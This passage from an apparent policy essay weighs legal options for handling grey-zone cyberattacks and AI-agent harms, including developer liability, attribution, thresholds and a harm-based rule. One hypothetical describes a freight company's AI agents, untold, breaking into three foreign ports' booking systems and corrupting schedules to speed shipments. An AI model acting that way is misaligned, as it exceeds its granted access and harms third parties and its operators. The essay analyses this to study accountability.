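Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue on ethical grounds for including AI developers. They hold developers morally responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even unintended ones, and include use in conflicts short of war. A developer can reduce its responsibility by testing what its models can do, hiding an identifying mark in their weights, and monitoring and reporting their use in conflicts. Such a mark might help investigators trace a model to its maker, though not to the person running it.

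Space law already applies something similar between states. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But the convention covers injury and property damage, and it's usually easy to find out who launched a satellite. A version for AI agents would have to cover lost income, and it would need records that connect an agent to whoever was running it.

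The table shows one plausible version of each option.

| Option | Definition | Threshold | Permitted responses | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty, following Maass | Unarmed action by a state against another's sovereignty, territory or independence | For leaders' criminal liability, a manifest violation of the UN Charter | Prosecution, extradition and shared intelligence; no force | The ICC or bodies under new treaties, with national police |
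| Agreed thresholds | Breach of an existing rule, such as sovereignty | An agreed level of harm, such as a one-day national outage | Retorsion and countermeasures | Each victim state, perhaps with its allies |
| Narrow ban | A named act, such as an autonomous attack on a power grid | None, since one act breaks the ban | Use of the incident channel, then existing legal responses | The governments that sign |
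| Harm-based rule | Unauthorised interference with computers by anyone | An agreed amount of loss or disruption | Orders to stop, help for victims and compensation | National regulators and courts, and a claims body between states |

### The case for a category, and the case against

#### Faster decisions

If governments had a category for these attacks, they could settle in advance which agency leads, how much evidence it needs and what it may do. Maass observes that an ambiguous attack can start a dispute inside the victim's government over who should respond. A single country could fix this with a written plan, which needs no other state's consent. But members of an alliance may have plans with different triggers, and a shared category would at least give them the same one.

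#### Harm that adds up

A separate category could also cover lost income and small losses that add up, which existing rules handle poorly. A treaty might treat linked operations as one breach once their combined cost reaches 0.05 per cent of the victim country's annual output, or roughly £1.5 billion for Britain. The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown would meet that threshold by itself if a state had ordered it, as would a campaign of 1,500 attacks costing £1 million each.

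Opponents would object that any such total depends on disputed estimates. An accused state would challenge the assumptions behind the figure for Jaguar Land Rover, for example. Supporters can answer that courts routinely estimate lost profits, and that governments could consult and send help while experts argued over the figure. This answer works for mild responses but less well for severe ones.

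#### Clearer warnings, or a licence

Publishing a line would deter rivals from crossing it, but they would also learn what they could get away with. Maass rejects a code for grey zone activity, modelled on the laws of war, for a related reason. In Maass's view, rules on when a state may properly interfere with another would give interventionist policies legal cover.

This objection partly applies to his own offence too, because leaders whose acts fall short of a "manifest" violation would commit no crime. Supporters could reply that an unlawful use of force stays unlawful even when it is too small to justify self-defence. This is legally sound, but states that operate in the grey zone have been exploiting the gap between what is unlawful and what justifies self-defence.

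#### A lower bar for coercion

New categories tend to bring new permissions, and Just Security describes a worrying recent example, a US memo that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign "Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organizations". A group can qualify if it commits cybercrime against the US government, an American or US interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. The intelligence agencies have to show the link to a government, and if they can't, companies may assume that the group qualifies. Doubt about attribution usually restrains a victim, but here it makes action easier. The memo includes other safeguards, but if the group turned out to be an intelligence unit, an American company would have attacked a foreign state.

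Supporters can fairly reply that the pressure for stronger responses already exists. France and Norway, among others, have suggested that economic damage might count as an armed attack or a use of force. A category that ruled out force could give such governments another way to treat a banking collapse as grave. Maass insists on a rigid distinction between armed and grey zone aggression for this reason. But the word "aggression" may work against him, because a government that has officially declared itself a victim of it may struggle to explain to voters why it isn't fighting back.

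#### Free speech

A separate category would threaten free speech most if it covered propaganda. Maass accepts that drafters would need to protect civil liberties, because propaganda can look like ordinary political speech. Governments that want to silence critics would have a reason to blur the difference. CFR's *A Divided Internet* reports that China has taught its model of internet control to at least thirty countries. In 2015, Tanzania passed cybersecurity laws resembling China's, and countries including Egypt, Vietnam and Zimbabwe have proposed or passed laws that imitate parts of the model, such as blocking websites.

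A definition that covered only interference with computer systems would avoid most of this danger. It would leave out forged documents and invented journalists, which is a real drawback. But the Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed had no measured effect, so on present evidence this omission seems less harmful than a treaty governing what people may say.

#### Attribution and the lack of state support

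Defining a new category would not help a victim find out who rented the server used against it. Supporters' best reply is that the response should depend on the strength of the evidence, so that a victim could get technical help without naming anyone but could impose sanctions only once it was fairly sure who was responsible. An independent investigator like the one Microsoft proposed could help with responses that depend on identifying the attacker, though intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share their secrets with it.

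The prospects for a worldwide treaty are poor. Several US allies say that existing law is enough. Maass concedes that the United States has often used grey zone methods itself and has shielded its citizens from international courts, while China, Russia and Iran have gained influence through such methods. Many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America distrust new legal doctrines that might license intervention, especially after NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya. Maass finds some hope in that Xi and Vladimir Putin both fear foreign-backed uprisings, which gives them a reason to want rules. But they would want the rules most likely to restrict speech.

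Maass therefore suggests that regional groups could start without the great powers. Even without Russia's signature, members could share evidence, prosecute hackers who travelled through their territory and help whichever of them came under attack. Such a treaty could therefore be useful even if it bound only countries that weren't attacking one another anyway.

### Two hard cases

#### Damage that nobody ordered

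Suppose a freight company tells its AI agents to get its containers moved sooner. Without being told to, the agents break into the booking systems of three foreign ports to move the containers up the queue, and they corrupt the schedules. Ships wait for six days, and businesses lose €80 million.

Maass's offence would not apply, because no state acted. Agreed thresholds would help only if the freight company's home government knew what was happening and failed to stop it. A ban on state attacks would not apply either, but the incident channel that came with it could be valuable, because the home government could use it to explain within hours that this was an accident and pass on the company's records before anyone on the ports' side started planning retaliation.

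Only the harm-based rule would compensate the ports' customers. A court would still have to divide the bill between the freight company and the developer of the AI model. Under Trusilo and Danks's test, the developer's share would depend on whether it could have foreseen the break-in and what it did to prevent one. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in a harbinger of "a new age of cyber strategy". After such a public warning, few developers could say they had no idea agents might do this. A small freight company might go bankrupt before it paid, so the rule would also need compulsory insurance or a state guarantee.

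#### A hundred small disruptions

Suppose a country suffers a hundred disruptions in one year, each costing about €2 million. One stops a clinic's appointments, another a bus company's ticket sales. Investigators link 60 to a foreign intelligence service and 25 to unrelated gangs, and can't explain the other 15. The total harm is about €200 million, but the country can blame the foreign state for only about €120 million of it.

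Maass's treaty has an advantage here because it would criminalise planning attacks as well as carrying them out, and a single plan might cover all 60. But prosecutors would still have to show that the whole series was grave enough and that particular leaders had directed it. That would probably take years, and the suspects would remain in their own countries.

A threshold of a one-day national outage would miss all of the attacks. If allies had instead agreed on an annual total of €100 million, the 60 attacks would exceed it. But if the accused state could show that investigators were wrong about 11 of them, the total would fall to €98 million, below the threshold.

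The narrow ban would not require adding attacks together, since each forbidden attack would break it. However, the victim would have to show each time that AI agents had acted autonomously, and a bus company's ticket office might not count as critical infrastructure.

The harm-based rule could cover all one hundred incidents, including the 15 unexplained ones, if a public or insurance fund paid for repairs. The threshold would have to be low enough to include a €2 million loss, and small firms would have to report their losses. But the foreign intelligence service would not appear in court or pay compensation, so the state behind most of the damage would lose nothing. A harm-based rule therefore suits the freight accident much better than a hostile campaign, for which the victim still needs retorsion or countermeasures.

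### AI or the harm?

Kurosaki argues that AI didn't create the gap in protection against harmless-looking intrusions, but made it more serious because AI models are now security assets and fall within it. This view fits the evidence better than the case for a separate category of AI attacks, which Rosen and Kraprayoon's description of AI agents as a new category of threat might suggest. NotPetya did far more damage than any attack that agents are known to have carried out, and a category that required AI would exclude it.

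A victim would also have trouble proving that AI was involved. If a rule applied only to AI, lawyers in the Binance case would argue about whether one hijacked tool was a material part of the theft, though the loss would be the same either way. Attackers could also hide their AI agents' involvement or do the last step by hand.

The category should therefore depend on the harm and on whether somebody interfered with a system without permission. AI matters more for the duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an environment in which about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million agents, nearly ninety each, and warn that it becomes much harder to trace who is accountable for the agents' actions. Organisations that run agents should have to record who gave each agent its goal, what access it had and who could switch it off. Ordinary programs rarely need such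 rules. Without these records, the businesses that lost €80 million at the ports might never find out whom to sue.
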